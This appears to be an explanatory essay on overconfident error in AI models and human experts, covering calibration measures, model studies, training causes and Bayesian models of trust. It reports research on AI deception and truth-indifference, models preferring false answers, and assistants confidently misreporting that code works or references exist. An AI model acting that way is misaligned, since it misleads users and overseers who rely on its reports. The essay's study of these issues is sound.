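# Overconfident error and long-run public trust in AI and experts

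## Confidence, error and trust: the terms and the question

Overconfidence is the habit of stating claims with more certainty than one's track record supports. Both human experts and AI systems that answer questions show it. It matters for public trust because most people cannot check what a doctor, an economist or an AI assistant tells them, and have to judge it partly by how sure the source sounds. The question is whether years of honest but overconfident errors reduce that trust, and whether they do so more or less than deliberate falsehoods do.

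*Calibration* is the match between a source's stated confidence and its accuracy. About 90% of the claims that a well-calibrated source makes with 90% confidence are true. The *confidence gap* is average stated confidence minus accuracy, and a positive gap is *overconfidence*. For example, if an AI assistant answers 100 factual questions, states 90% confidence in each answer and gets 70 right, its confidence gap is 90 − 70 = 20 percentage points. If it had stated 70% confidence each time, the gap would have been zero with the same 30 mistakes. Few sources give percentages, but their wording also implies a level of confidence. A flat assertion implies near certainty, and "I might be mistaken" implies much less.

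Even with a gap of zero, a user may not know which answers to doubt. If a model gives 70% confidence to each of a hundred answers and gets seventy right, its confidence doesn't help the user find the thirty errors. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, use "discrimination" to mean the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Without it, a model that withholds doubtful answers also withholds many correct ones. In their simulation, a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate had to discard 52% of its correct answers to cut errors to 5% by declining doubtful questions.

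### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

*Trust* is a person's willingness to depend on a source in a matter they cannot fully check. It is an attitude of the audience, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the source, so people can trust an untrustworthy source or distrust a trustworthy one. *Reliance* is what people do with the source's advice, whatever they say about trusting it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measured trust and reliance separately. Participants worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI assistant and rated their trust in it from 0 to 10 after each one. The study measured reliance by how often participants switched to the assistant's answer after first disagreeing with it. Switching to a wrong answer counted as over-reliance, and refusing to switch to a right one counted as under-reliance.

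Many philosophers think trust involves something beyond reliance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* reports Annette Baier's view that trust can be betrayed, while mere reliance can only be disappointed. People who rely on an alarm clock, for example, don't feel betrayed when it breaks. It is unsettled whether people can trust a chatbot in this sense or only rely on it, and the answer affects how bitterly they will react to its mistakes. They may also feel bitter toward the company that sold it.

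According to the same encyclopedia entry, a trusting person relies on the other party being both competent and willing to do the thing. For a source of information, this gives *competence trust*, the belief that it is able to get things right, and *integrity trust*, the belief that it is honest. Psychologists distinguish between breaches of the two, and *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apology and denial as remedies for each. Overconfidence is hard to classify as a breach of one or the other. The assistant's thirty wrong answers bear on its competence, but the 90% confidence stated beside them also overstated how much it knew. Some users will put that down to poor self-knowledge, while others will see it as salesmanship and so have a complaint about honesty as well.

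### Four ways of saying something false

Suppose a customer asks a pharmacist whether two medicines are safe together, and they are not. A pharmacist who has checked the references and answers "probably, but read the leaflet" has made an *honest error*, with no more confidence than the evidence allowed. If the same pharmacist, with the same belief, answers "completely safe", that is a *confident error*, a false claim made with high confidence by a source that believes it or has no intent to mislead. A pharmacist who says "completely safe" without checking, to shorten the queue, is indifferent to the truth. One who knows about the interaction and wants the sale commits *deceit*, which is making a claim one believes to be false in order to mislead. The customer hears the same words in the last three cases and learns which case it was much later, if at all.

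Philosophers separate error from deception in much the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes mere error from lying, and accidental misleading from deception, which requires the deceiver to have an intention or goal.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used "bullshit" as a technical term for indifference to truth. In a passage reproduced in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, a liar misrepresents the facts or his beliefs about them, while a bullshitter misrepresents what he is up to and may even say something true. In 2024 Hicks, Humphries and Slater, three philosophers at the University of Glasgow, applied the term to ChatGPT, arguing that a language model picks likely next words and that nothing in this procedure aims at truth. But in *Correction* (2024), a notice amending their article, they write that they are not confident that chatbots have any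 intentions at all. Frankfurt describes the bullshitter as trying to hide what he is up to, which something without intentions cannot do. It is therefore safest to apply the term to chatbots in a weaker sense, meaning only a lack of concern for truth.

Even the weaker charge of indifference to truth depends on how a system is trained. Penalising false outputs pushes a system somewhat towards accuracy, so indifference is better treated as a matter of degree. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) introduces an index of this indifference and a test of 2,400 scenarios across 100 AI assistants, and reports that training on human raters' preferences made the indifference markedly worse.

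Confident error in a language model also has two forms. In the first, the model gives conflicting answers when someone asks it the same question several times. It is then measurably uncertain, and a stated confidence of 90% misrepresents that uncertainty. In the second, the model gives the same wrong answer every time, so its stated confidence at least matches its internal state. Yona and colleagues call these cases "honest mistakes", which only more knowledge can fix. A person who felt 60% sure but claimed to be 90% sure would be close to deceiving others about his own mind. Whether the same is true of a model depends on whether it has anything that can properly be called intent.

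### Intent, and the standard of negligent falsehood

Showing that a speaker was deceitful requires showing what the speaker believed. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), an AI system deceives only if it misleads while holding an accurate internal representation of the facts. Researchers can sometimes identify such a representation by examining the model's internal workings. Where they cannot, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes the concept of honesty as "operationally undefined".

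A system's behaviour alone is a poor guide to whether it is deceiving anyone. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, imagines a program that tosses two coins. The first toss determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the second whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time the result reads like a plan to commit a crime and conceal it, though nothing in the program selects concealment for its effect on anyone. He adds a case closer to real chatbots. A user asks a model to choose a secret number and reply only that it has done so. Several turns later the user asks for the number, and the model answers 7. The model need not have chosen a number earlier. If every step before the last question is deterministic, the model is in the same state in every replay of the game, but random sampling of the final reply can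 still produce different numbers. The model may therefore appear to lie about a hidden choice that it never made.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, give a more general reason in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. An observer who knows two of the three among an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can often infer the other. We understand animals' drives fairly well, so we can infer something about their beliefs from their actions. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the beliefs and the goals. Changing the prompt can change what the model appears to believe or make it play a role. In plain conversation, the model's only actions are its utterances, so the observer has no other behavior to compare them with.

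AI deceit is still possible. Smith and colleagues think it can be identified in principle, and more easily in systems that act as well as talk. Shkolnikov himself reports experiments on two families of open models in which the recipient's knowledge affected the model's preference for a false answer. But nobody can establish the motive for most false statements that an assistant makes to the public.

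Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, therefore propose to judge the statement and leave the motive alone. They separate three properties, which in their strictest form hold for every statement S:

- *Honest*: if the system states S, it believes S.
- *Undeluded*: if the system believes S, then S is true.
- *Truthful*: if the system states S, then S is true.

A system that is honest and undeluded is truthful, but honesty alone doesn't make its statements true. The assistant with thirty wrong answers could be honest if it believed them. A rule that required only honesty would also be unsafe to enforce. A developer could build a system so opaque that no inspector could find its beliefs. If training rewards a falsehood while an inspector checks for sincerity, the easiest way for the system to satisfy both is to believe the falsehood.

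Their alternative is a standard against *negligent falsehoods*, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, where the system could feasibly have recognised this. An assessor would consider the information the system had, what AI of its day could do with the topic, and how strict the field is about evidence, but not why the system made the statement. Confidence matters because Evans and colleagues allow that a claim more likely true than false may still fail if its wording suggests much more certainty than it deserves. For example, an answer with a 70% chance of being right, presented at 90%, could count as negligent, provided the system or its developer could have known the lower figure.

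A known weakness of the proposal is that somebody must decide what is likely to be false, and political interests could capture that role, a concern raised in the proposal itself. It is also limited as a guide to trust because it deliberately ignores the speaker's motive and the listener's reaction. Leaving these out is sensible in a rule for developers, but people judge motives all the time, on thin evidence, and a user who concludes that the assistant lied will act on that conclusion whether or not the assistant intended to deceive.

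### When falling trust is a correction

In 2021 Evans and colleagues wrote that the frequent falsehoods of GPT-3, an early large language model, did little harm, partly because most people knew not to trust it. Low trust in an unreliable source protects people from its errors. *Warranted trust* is trust that matches the source's accuracy, and any fall towards that level corrects excess trust.

The *perception gap* measures this as the accuracy an audience attributes to a source minus the source's real accuracy. Suppose users of the assistant that gets 70 answers in 100 right believe it gets 88 right. The gap is +18 points. After a year of visible mistakes, they lower their estimate to 70, and the gap closes. A pollster would report a steep loss of trust, but the users are better off because their trust is now warranted. If their estimate fell further, to 40, the gap would be −30 points, and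 they would be rejecting good answers along with bad. According to the same paper, audiences that cannot tell true statements from false ones can disbelieve the falsehoods only by disbelieving the truths as well.

A *trust collapse* is a damaging fall in trust that goes well below the level accuracy warrants, spreads beyond the source at fault, and does not soon reverse. Trust usually concerns a particular task, so an assistant's invented legal citations are weak grounds for doubting its arithmetic and no grounds for doubting a hospital. But they may be fair grounds for doubting a rival company's assistant that was trained in much the same way. The warranted level of trust also changes. If the assistant improves from 70 right answers to 90 while the public still expects 70, people now trust it too little, even though surveys show no change in trust. Distinguishing a correction from the start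 of a collapse therefore requires tracking accuracy as well as trust.

### The rival answers

Yona and colleagues warn in their paper's title that confident errors undermine trust. On this view, people forgive a doctor who is sometimes wrong if she separates a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis, but they stop listening to one who is equally sure of both. Similarly, an AI system could keep making mistakes without losing its users' trust if it hedged where it was uncertain. The argument is plausible, but the paper's evidence is about how well models can distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones. Yona and colleagues assume that users withdraw trust over months or years.

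Others doubt that people notice such errors. People can hold an error against a source only if they get *outcome feedback*, information that shows whether the claim was right, and for much advice they never do. The danger would then be too much trust. Srinivasan and Thomason found that doctors accepted 26% of the AI assistant's misdiagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. Doctors with low trust also rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, against 40% otherwise. The doctors reported their own trust, so something else about them or the cases may explain part of the difference. The assistant was also well calibrated, which means that high trust can mislead people even when the source is not overconfident. Every participant saw the correct answer after each problem, which patients and voters seldom do.

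A third view is that deceit damages trust more than error does. Kurt Dirks, one of the psychologists behind the 2004 work on apology and denial, explained in the WashU news article *Removing the shadow of suspicion* that trust is very hard to repair once people attribute a breach to someone's integrity, because the bad act outweighs any later show of repentance. Baier's contrast between betrayal and disappointment fits this view. If it is right, a source can keep the public's trust through many confident errors and lose it through one exposed lie. But audiences cannot see intent, so a confident error that they take for a lie could damage trust as much as a real lie. Whether an error does as much damage as deceit would then depend on how the source explains itself afterwards.

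Finally, trust may have little to do with accuracy. People may first ask whose side a source is on, and believe the economist or health agency whose conclusions suit their party, their livelihood or their way of life. Russell Hardin's theory of trust, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supports this idea. It holds that to trust someone is to expect that he has made your interests part of his own, and a perfect forecasting record does not establish that. If this answer is correct, two groups shown the same record of right and wrong claims will still trust the source to different degrees, and better calibration will win back few of the people who distrust it.

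## How overconfident AI systems and experts are

In the broader studies, language models and human forecasters are both somewhat overconfident, with confidence exceeding accuracy by about 2 to 12 percentage points on average. The gap varies widely between tasks. One recent model was almost perfectly calibrated on average in one test, but a version of it was 51 points overconfident in another.

### How researchers measure calibration

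The usual way to measure overconfidence is to group claims by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions. She gives ten of them 60%, and eight come true. She gives the other ten 90%, and seven come true. She was 20 points underconfident in the first group and 20 points overconfident in the second. These errors cancel out across all 20 predictions, where her average confidence and accuracy were both 75%, so her overall confidence gap is zero.

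The *expected calibration error* (ECE) prevents this cancelling. It takes the size of each group's gap, ignores the sign, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = sum over groups of (claims in group ÷ all claims) × |average confidence − accuracy|

For the forecaster this is ½ × 20 + ½ × 20 = 20 points. The result depends partly on where the analyst sets the boundaries between groups.

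The *Brier score*, which doesn't require grouping claims, is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, so lower is better. A false claim scores 0.81 if the source gave it 90% and 0.36 if the source gave it 60%. If the real chance that a claim is true is q, the expected score for stating p is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The first term is zero only when p equals q, so a source does best by reporting its honest estimate. The second term shrinks as q approaches 0 or 1, so a source that knows more gets a better Brier score even if its calibration is no better.

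AUROC measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 0.5, confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones, and at 1 it separates them perfectly. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, language models mostly scored between 0.70 and 0.85 on factual questions. Their simulated model, which had to discard 52% of its correct answers, had an AUROC of 0.71. With an AUROC of 0.85, it would still have had to discard about 28%.

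### Measurements of language models

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models were 88% confident in their answers but got 79% right. They were overconfident on logic problems from the law-school admission test and when judging whether a supplied answer was false. All but the smallest model were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

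To vary only the difficulty, the researchers had the models guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die. The models also stated the chance that their guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth, and the researchers calculated the real chance from US life tables. The models claimed a 34.2% chance of being within one year, but the real chance was 9.6%. They claimed an 80.5% chance of being within 20 years, and the real chance was 92.0%.

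Psychologists have known this pattern in people as the *hard-easy effect* since the 1970s. When questions get harder, accuracy drops further than confidence does. The average gap between confidence and accuracy therefore depends on the difficulty of the test as well as on the model.

Some newer models do well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. Some were nearly impossible to answer from memory, such as one about the fifth word of a certain chapter of a Harry Potter novel. Someone who guesses at random among four options and reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, and Opus 4.6 was, if anything, underconfident. But five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite came last at 0.367,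 although it was one of Google's most recent models. Part of this ranking reflects knowledge, as explained above. The human comparison score of 0.105 comes from a single volunteer with internet access and one minute per question.

Three more studies tested models from around mid-2026. The first row for GPT-5.6 Sol below covers *agentic* question answering, in which the model works through material to find its answer.

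| Model | Task | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 models, 2024–25 | Six question sets | 88% | 79% | +9 | Michael and colleagues |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Agentic question answering | about 98% | about 82% | +16 | *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Matching texts to authors | 64% | 63% | +1 | Lee |
| Claude Fable 5 | Matching texts to authors | 67% | 94% | −27 | Lee |
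| DeepSeek V4 | Matching texts to authors | 88% | 23% | +65 | Lee |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | Solving open maths problems | 62% | 10% | +51 | Khaitan and colleagues |

The first of the three, *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), audited models from six laboratories. GPT-5.6 Sol reported 90–100% confidence in nearly all its answers, so its ratings were little help in telling good answers from bad. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

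Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each to its author, aged 17, 28 or 45. Most models attributed the 17-year-old's answer, which was the most formal, to an adult. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 showed no detectable relation between confidence and correctness. Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak (0.12). GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence almost exactly matched its accuracy, but its confidence in individual answers didn't help identify its mistakes.

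Lee's results are weak evidence about models in general. Her 3,225 scored responses are repeated attempts at the same three texts, which she chose because their style suggests the wrong author. She warns against treating the figures as typical rates.

The largest confidence gap for a GPT-5.6 model comes from Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least an even chance of solving, and to estimate its chance for each. They then removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, which left 87. The model's estimates implied about 54 solutions, but it found 9. It solved 2 of the 42 problems it had given a 50–59% chance and 3 of the 8 it had given 80–89%. It was overconfident in every group, so its calibration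 error equals its confidence gap, about 51 percentage points. It still tended to give higher estimates to the problems it solved than to those it didn't (AUROC 0.71).

The way the list was made exaggerates the gap. Anyone who picks the problems that look most solvable will pick many whose difficulty they have underestimated, and the study has no estimates below 50% to balance them. On the other hand, the model had predicted solutions within one or two sessions, but the researchers ran it and parallel copies on the list for almost three weeks.

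GPT-5.6 Sol and its Ultra version have gaps of 1, 16 and 51 points in three studies, so no single figure describes how overconfident the model is. The hard-easy effect probably explains part of the spread. It also means that people who learn to trust an assistant on easy questions will encounter its worst overconfidence on hard ones, which they are less able to check. All these studies asked for confidence as a number, but in ordinary use people mostly have to infer it from a chatbot's wording. Models released after mid-2026 may behave differently.

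### Why language models become overconfident

A language model first learns, in *pretraining*, to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of documents. Developers then turn it into an assistant in *post-training*, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer people prefer. Most of the overconfidence seems to come from post-training.

Pretraining favours calibration. It penalises a model more when it gave less probability to the text that followed. A model that consistently gave too much probability to the continuations it rated most likely could reduce the penalty by lowering those probabilities, so training tends to remove the excess. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's own measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training.

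A calibrated model still makes mistakes. Birthdays, for example, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has hardly seen. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may correctly spread its probability over many dates, but whichever date it prints reads as a flat assertion. Post-training could teach it to print "I don't know" instead, but often doesn't. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, which has been through post-training, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, none in the right season.

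Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six openly available post-trained models with their pretrained versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 points on average but also raised the calibration error by 13.1 points. Putting the questions in a chat format added another 2.7 points.

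Training on human preferences is a likely cause of overconfidence in AI assistants. Developers use people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then adjust the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Earlier research cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that reward models often give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are correct. The assistant can therefore raise its score by sounding surer without becoming more accurate.

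The same study found that models are more confident in answers that appear to be their own. The researchers showed each model a question with a proposed answer, placed in either the assistant's or the user's part of the conversation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. Averaged over the six models, confidence was 16 to 27 points higher when the same answer appeared to be the model's own, depending on how the researchers asked. The top of this range, given as "up to 26%" in the paper's abstract, came from asking for a rating in words such as "low" or "very high". For individual models, the difference ranged from under 2 points to 46. The researchers tested all four options for every question, so most of the answers that appeared to be the model's own were wrong ones they had supplied. Presenting an answer as the user's is therefore a simple way to get a more cautious estimate,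 at least from open models of this size (4 to 70 billion parameters). The experiment didn't include the large commercial assistants that most people use.

Kalai and colleagues (three of the four work at OpenAI) blame tests for much of AI models' overconfidence. Developers compare models on public benchmarks and train them to do well there. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that is 20% sure of each of ten answers can expect two points if it guesses and will get none if it says "I don't know" each time. Nine of the ten well-known benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave only partial credit.

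Their remedy is to charge for wrong answers and to state the charge in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a confidence threshold that the test-setter chooses. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score from answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The model should answer if this expected score is more than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t), which is positive, gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, or p − pt > t − pt, which simplifies to p > t. So the model should answer only when its confidence exceeds the threshold. A wrong answer loses 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 (the paper mistakenly prints 2), and 9 points at t = 0.9. With t = 0.75, a model that is 70% sure has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points from answering and should decline, while one that is 80% sure has an expected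 score of +0.2 and should answer. Ordinary benchmarks correspond to t = 0.

The argument explains well why models guess, but it explains less fully why they state 98% confidence when they are right 82% of the time. Ordinary benchmarks don't score stated confidence, so they neither reward nor penalize exaggerating it. The proposed scoring wouldn't penalize it either, because with a threshold of t = 0.75 a model would answer at both 82% and 98% confidence. Only a rule such as the Brier score, applied to the stated confidence, would penalize the exaggeration. The argument also rests on theory and a survey of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it made fewer confident errors.

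It is also unclear whether more capable models will solve the problem by themselves. In the life-expectancy test of Michael and colleagues, the correlation between stated confidence and the real chance of being right was 0.94 for *reasoning models*, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and 0.48 for the other models. But Yona and colleagues cite several studies in which longer reasoning led models to state more falsehoods and decline fewer of the questions they should have declined. These findings are compatible, because reasoning may improve the confidence estimates that models give on request while also making them more likely to answer when no one has asked for an estimate.

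### Human experts and forecasters

*Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) reports that reviews of earlier research put people's average overconfidence at about 9 points. The figure for the 11 language models is the same, but the questions were different and the match may be chance.

Political experts did worse in a long-term study of their forecasts that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. As Moore and colleagues summarise it, the experts were overconfident by 12 points on average, by over 20 points on long-range forecasts in their own fields, and by about 3 points on short-range questions outside their fields. Their specialist knowledge did not make them more accurate than people forecasting outside their specialism. Extra knowledge can make people more confident without making them correspondingly more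 accurate, as happened in a 1965 experiment when psychologists making diagnoses read more of a patient's life history.

Forecasters were much better calibrated in the tournament that Moore and colleagues analysed. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, asked questions such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions. On average they were 65.4% confident and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of 2.1 points. They did badly only when they claimed complete certainty. Those forecasts, about 8% of the total, came true 84% of the time, less often than forecasts made at 95%.

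The conditions differed from Tetlock's. Every forecast was a set of probabilities that had to add up to 100%, and the organisers computed a Brier score for each question once the outcome was known. Forecasters saw their scores on a leaderboard, so they had the prompt, unambiguous feedback that Tetlock's experts had lacked. Some also took an hour of online training about probability and overconfidence, and some worked in teams. The organisers assigned training and teamwork at random, so their effects are the best established. Among people working alone, training cut overconfidence from 4.3 points to 2.0, and the benefit lasted the whole forecasting year. Trained forecasters in teams were only 0.7 points overconfident.

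The effects of scoring and feedback are less certain because everyone in the tournament received both. Moore and colleagues strongly suspect that feedback mattered, citing weather forecasters, who get it daily and are known to be well calibrated. Practice alone seems to have done little, since people in their third year were no better calibrated than people in their first. Calibration was also good from the start, which makes gradual learning from feedback a less likely explanation.

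The kind of question may also explain much of the contrast. The tournament's questions stayed open for 114 days on average, and the volunteers were well educated but not selected for expertise in the topics. The closest match in Tetlock's data is experts' short-range forecasts outside their own field, where the gap was 3 points, close to the tournament's 2. The large gaps appeared in specialists' long-range forecasts in their own field, which the tournament didn't test.

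The public usually hears from experts under those conditions. A specialist on television speaks about her own field, often about the distant future, and rarely gives a probability that could be scored later. Moore and colleagues add that experts who appear in the media or sell books have more to gain from bold claims than the volunteers they studied. Tetlock's 12 to 20 points are therefore probably a better estimate of overconfidence among public experts on politics than the tournament's 2. The gap may be much smaller for experts who get quick, clear feedback, as weather forecasters do.

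## What models of learning predict about trust after error

Unlike forecasters who get a score after each question, the public has to infer a source's overconfidence from whatever outcomes it happens to hear about. In a simple model of a listener who weighs evidence correctly, a confident error reduces trust more than a hedged one, but overconfidence can go unnoticed for months, and trust falls only as far as the source deserves. A deeper or more lasting fall needs some further cause, such as the listener suspecting the source's motives, no longer consulting it, or judging it by opinions she already holds.

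### A listener who keeps score

Suppose a source says it is "95% sure" of every answer. The listener thinks that it is either calibrated, and so right 95% of the time, or overconfident and right only 70% of the time. The *odds* that it is calibrated are the probability that it is calibrated divided by the probability that it is overconfident. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs, gives the odds after each outcome:

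new odds = old odds × (chance of the outcome if calibrated ÷ chance of the outcome if overconfident)

A wrong answer multiplies the odds that a source is right 95% of the time, rather than 70%, by 0.05/0.30, or 1/6. A right answer multiplies them by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36. Six right answers together multiply the odds by a little over 6, so it takes about six to offset one error.

A listener who thinks a source is equally likely to be 95% or 70% accurate expects its next answer to have an 82.5% chance of being right. After one error, she puts the odds that the source is 95% accurate at 1 to 6, and expects its next answer to have a 73.6% chance of being right.

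If the source instead says "70% sure" and is either calibrated or right only 45% of the time, the possible confidence gap is still 25 points. But an error lowers the odds that the source is calibrated by less, multiplying them by 0.30/0.55, or about 0.55, because even a calibrated source is wrong 30% of the time when it says 70%. By contrast, a source that claims complete certainty and is wrong once cannot be calibrated.

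The table repeats the calculation for four levels of stated confidence, each with a possible gap of 25 points. For the last column, we assume that the source really is overconfident and use the average effect of a checked answer.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy if overconfident | One error divides the odds by | Right answers needed to offset one error | Checked answers before even odds fall to 1 to 20 |
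|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 74% | 26 | 11 | 5 |
| 95% | 70% | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| 85% | 60% | 2.7 | 3 | 16 |
| 70% | 45% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 22 |

An overconfident source is therefore harder to detect when it sounds less sure. A listener needs more than twice as many checked answers to detect the overconfidence when the source claims 70% confidence as when it claims 95%. Mild overconfidence may never be detected. If a source claims 95% confidence and is right 90% of the time, its record fits "right 95% of the time" better than "right 70% of the time", so a listener who considers only those two possibilities will eventually conclude that the source is calibrated.

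This listener never expects less than 70% accuracy, however many errors she sees. If the source is right 70% of the time, losing trust brings her expectation closer to its true accuracy and never below it.

### When few answers are checked

If the source is right 70% of the time, a listener must check about nine answers on average to move from even odds to odds of 1 to 20. If she checks one answer in twenty, she will need about 185 answers, or six months at one a day. By then she will have received about 55 wrong answers and noticed about three of them.

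Early on, most users of such a source come to trust it more. Suppose 1,000 people start with even odds and each checks one answer. About 700 find it right and raise their estimate of the source's accuracy from 82.5% to 84.4%. The other 300 lower theirs to 73.6%. The average estimate falls only to 81.1%, which an opinion survey could easily miss.

Trust can then drop suddenly when many outcomes come to light together. Suppose a newspaper checks 20 of the source's old answers and reports that 14 were right and 6 wrong. A reader who gave even odds the day before that the source was calibrated now puts them at about 1 to 650. The reader has made months of overdue corrections in one day, even though the source is no worse than it was.

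People also tend to notice errors more easily than successes, which can make them underestimate a good source. Take a calibrated source that gives 1,000 answers with 95% confidence, 50 of them wrong. If listeners notice half of the errors but confirm only one right answer in twenty, they see 25 errors and about 48 successes. Unless they allow for this, they will think the source is right about two-thirds of the time. News coverage that reports failures and ignores routine successes could have the same effect.

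### When every error points the same way

A listener may also ask whose interests the errors serve. Suppose an adviser to a drug company makes five errors about side effects, and all five understate the danger. If honest errors are equally likely to overstate or understate it, the chance of this is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32. If the adviser always errs in the company's favour, the chance is 1. The pattern multiplies the odds of bias by 32. A listener who had put the probability of bias at 1% should raise it to about 24%, and one who had put it at 50% should raise it to about 97%.

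Suspicion of bias can push trust below the floor of 70%. If only half of the drugs are safe, an adviser who calls every drug safe is right half the time and gives no useful information, while an honest adviser who is right 70% of the time still does. A listener who mistakes the honest adviser for the biased one will expect him to be right only about 50% of the time. Honest errors can therefore lead to a collapse of trust, even if the listener reasons correctly from what she sees.

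The factor of 32 holds under two conditions. First, the listener must have had that particular bias in mind beforehand. If five errors in either direction would have made her suspicious, the factor is 16. Second, the errors must be independent. An honest adviser who based all five answers on the same flawed trial has made one mistake, and its direction multiplies the odds of bias by only 2. Listeners seldom know which errors share a cause, so they can easily mistake the effects of a single misconception for bias.

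Overconfident errors are especially likely to raise this suspicion, because claiming too much usually makes the source look better. If an AI assistant wrongly reports that its program works, that its summary is complete and that its references exist, each error makes the product seem more capable than it is. The user sees only that the errors all favour the seller, although training that rewards confident answers could produce the same pattern without anyone intending to mislead.

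In Sobel's (1985) economic model, *A Theory of Credibility*, a person must decide whether to trust a source whose motives are uncertain. The source can show its reliability only through its conduct, so it becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. A hostile source has reason to do the same for a while, and then to lie when the gain exceeds the value of its reputation. A long record of accuracy is therefore good evidence of competence but weaker evidence of integrity, particularly if the stakes so far have been low.

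Honest mistakes make a hostile source harder to detect. If well-meaning sources never made mistakes, a single false statement would expose a hostile one. But if well-meaning sources make false statements 5% of the time and hostile ones do so half the time, a false statement divides the odds that a source is well-meaning by only 10. A hostile source with a long good record can therefore pass off a lie as a mistake.

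### Why distrust can outlast its cause

People who keep consulting a source will eventually correct a mistaken opinion of it, but those who stop get no more evidence. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls the resulting bias the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that has jumped on a hot stove and afterwards will not jump even on a cold one.

The listener who keeps score can show the same bias. Suppose she has another source that she expects to be right 75% of the time, so she will leave the new one if her estimate of its accuracy falls below that. Her estimate starts at 82.5%. An error in the first answer she checks lowers it to 73.6%, and an error in the second, after one right answer, leaves it at 74.6%, so she leaves in both cases. If the first error comes after two right answers, her estimate is 75.9% and she stays. If the new source is right 95% of the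 time, about one listener in ten will see an error within two checks and leave. These listeners made a reasonable decision on the evidence they had, but they will not see the later answers that would have changed their minds. Listeners who think too well of a source keep using it, so they are more likely to discover their mistake.

This is one reason why learning from experience is biased against risky and novel options, as Denrell and March found. A new source has no past successes to offset an early error. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (2024) shows mathematically that the bias remains even when people consult an option less often instead of abandoning it, and that most learners who follow Bayes' rule will also undervalue that option.

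Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable memory all reduce the bias, but that slow learners are also more likely to persist with a bad option. If trust works the same way, people who learn slowly would give a calibrated source time to recover from an unlucky start, but would also stay longer with an overconfident one.

Other learning habits can have the opposite effect on trust. Fujikawa, in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, compares this effect with people's tendency to rely on small samples. A small sample often contains no errors. Among people who check five answers from a source that is right 70% of the time, 17% will find all five correct.

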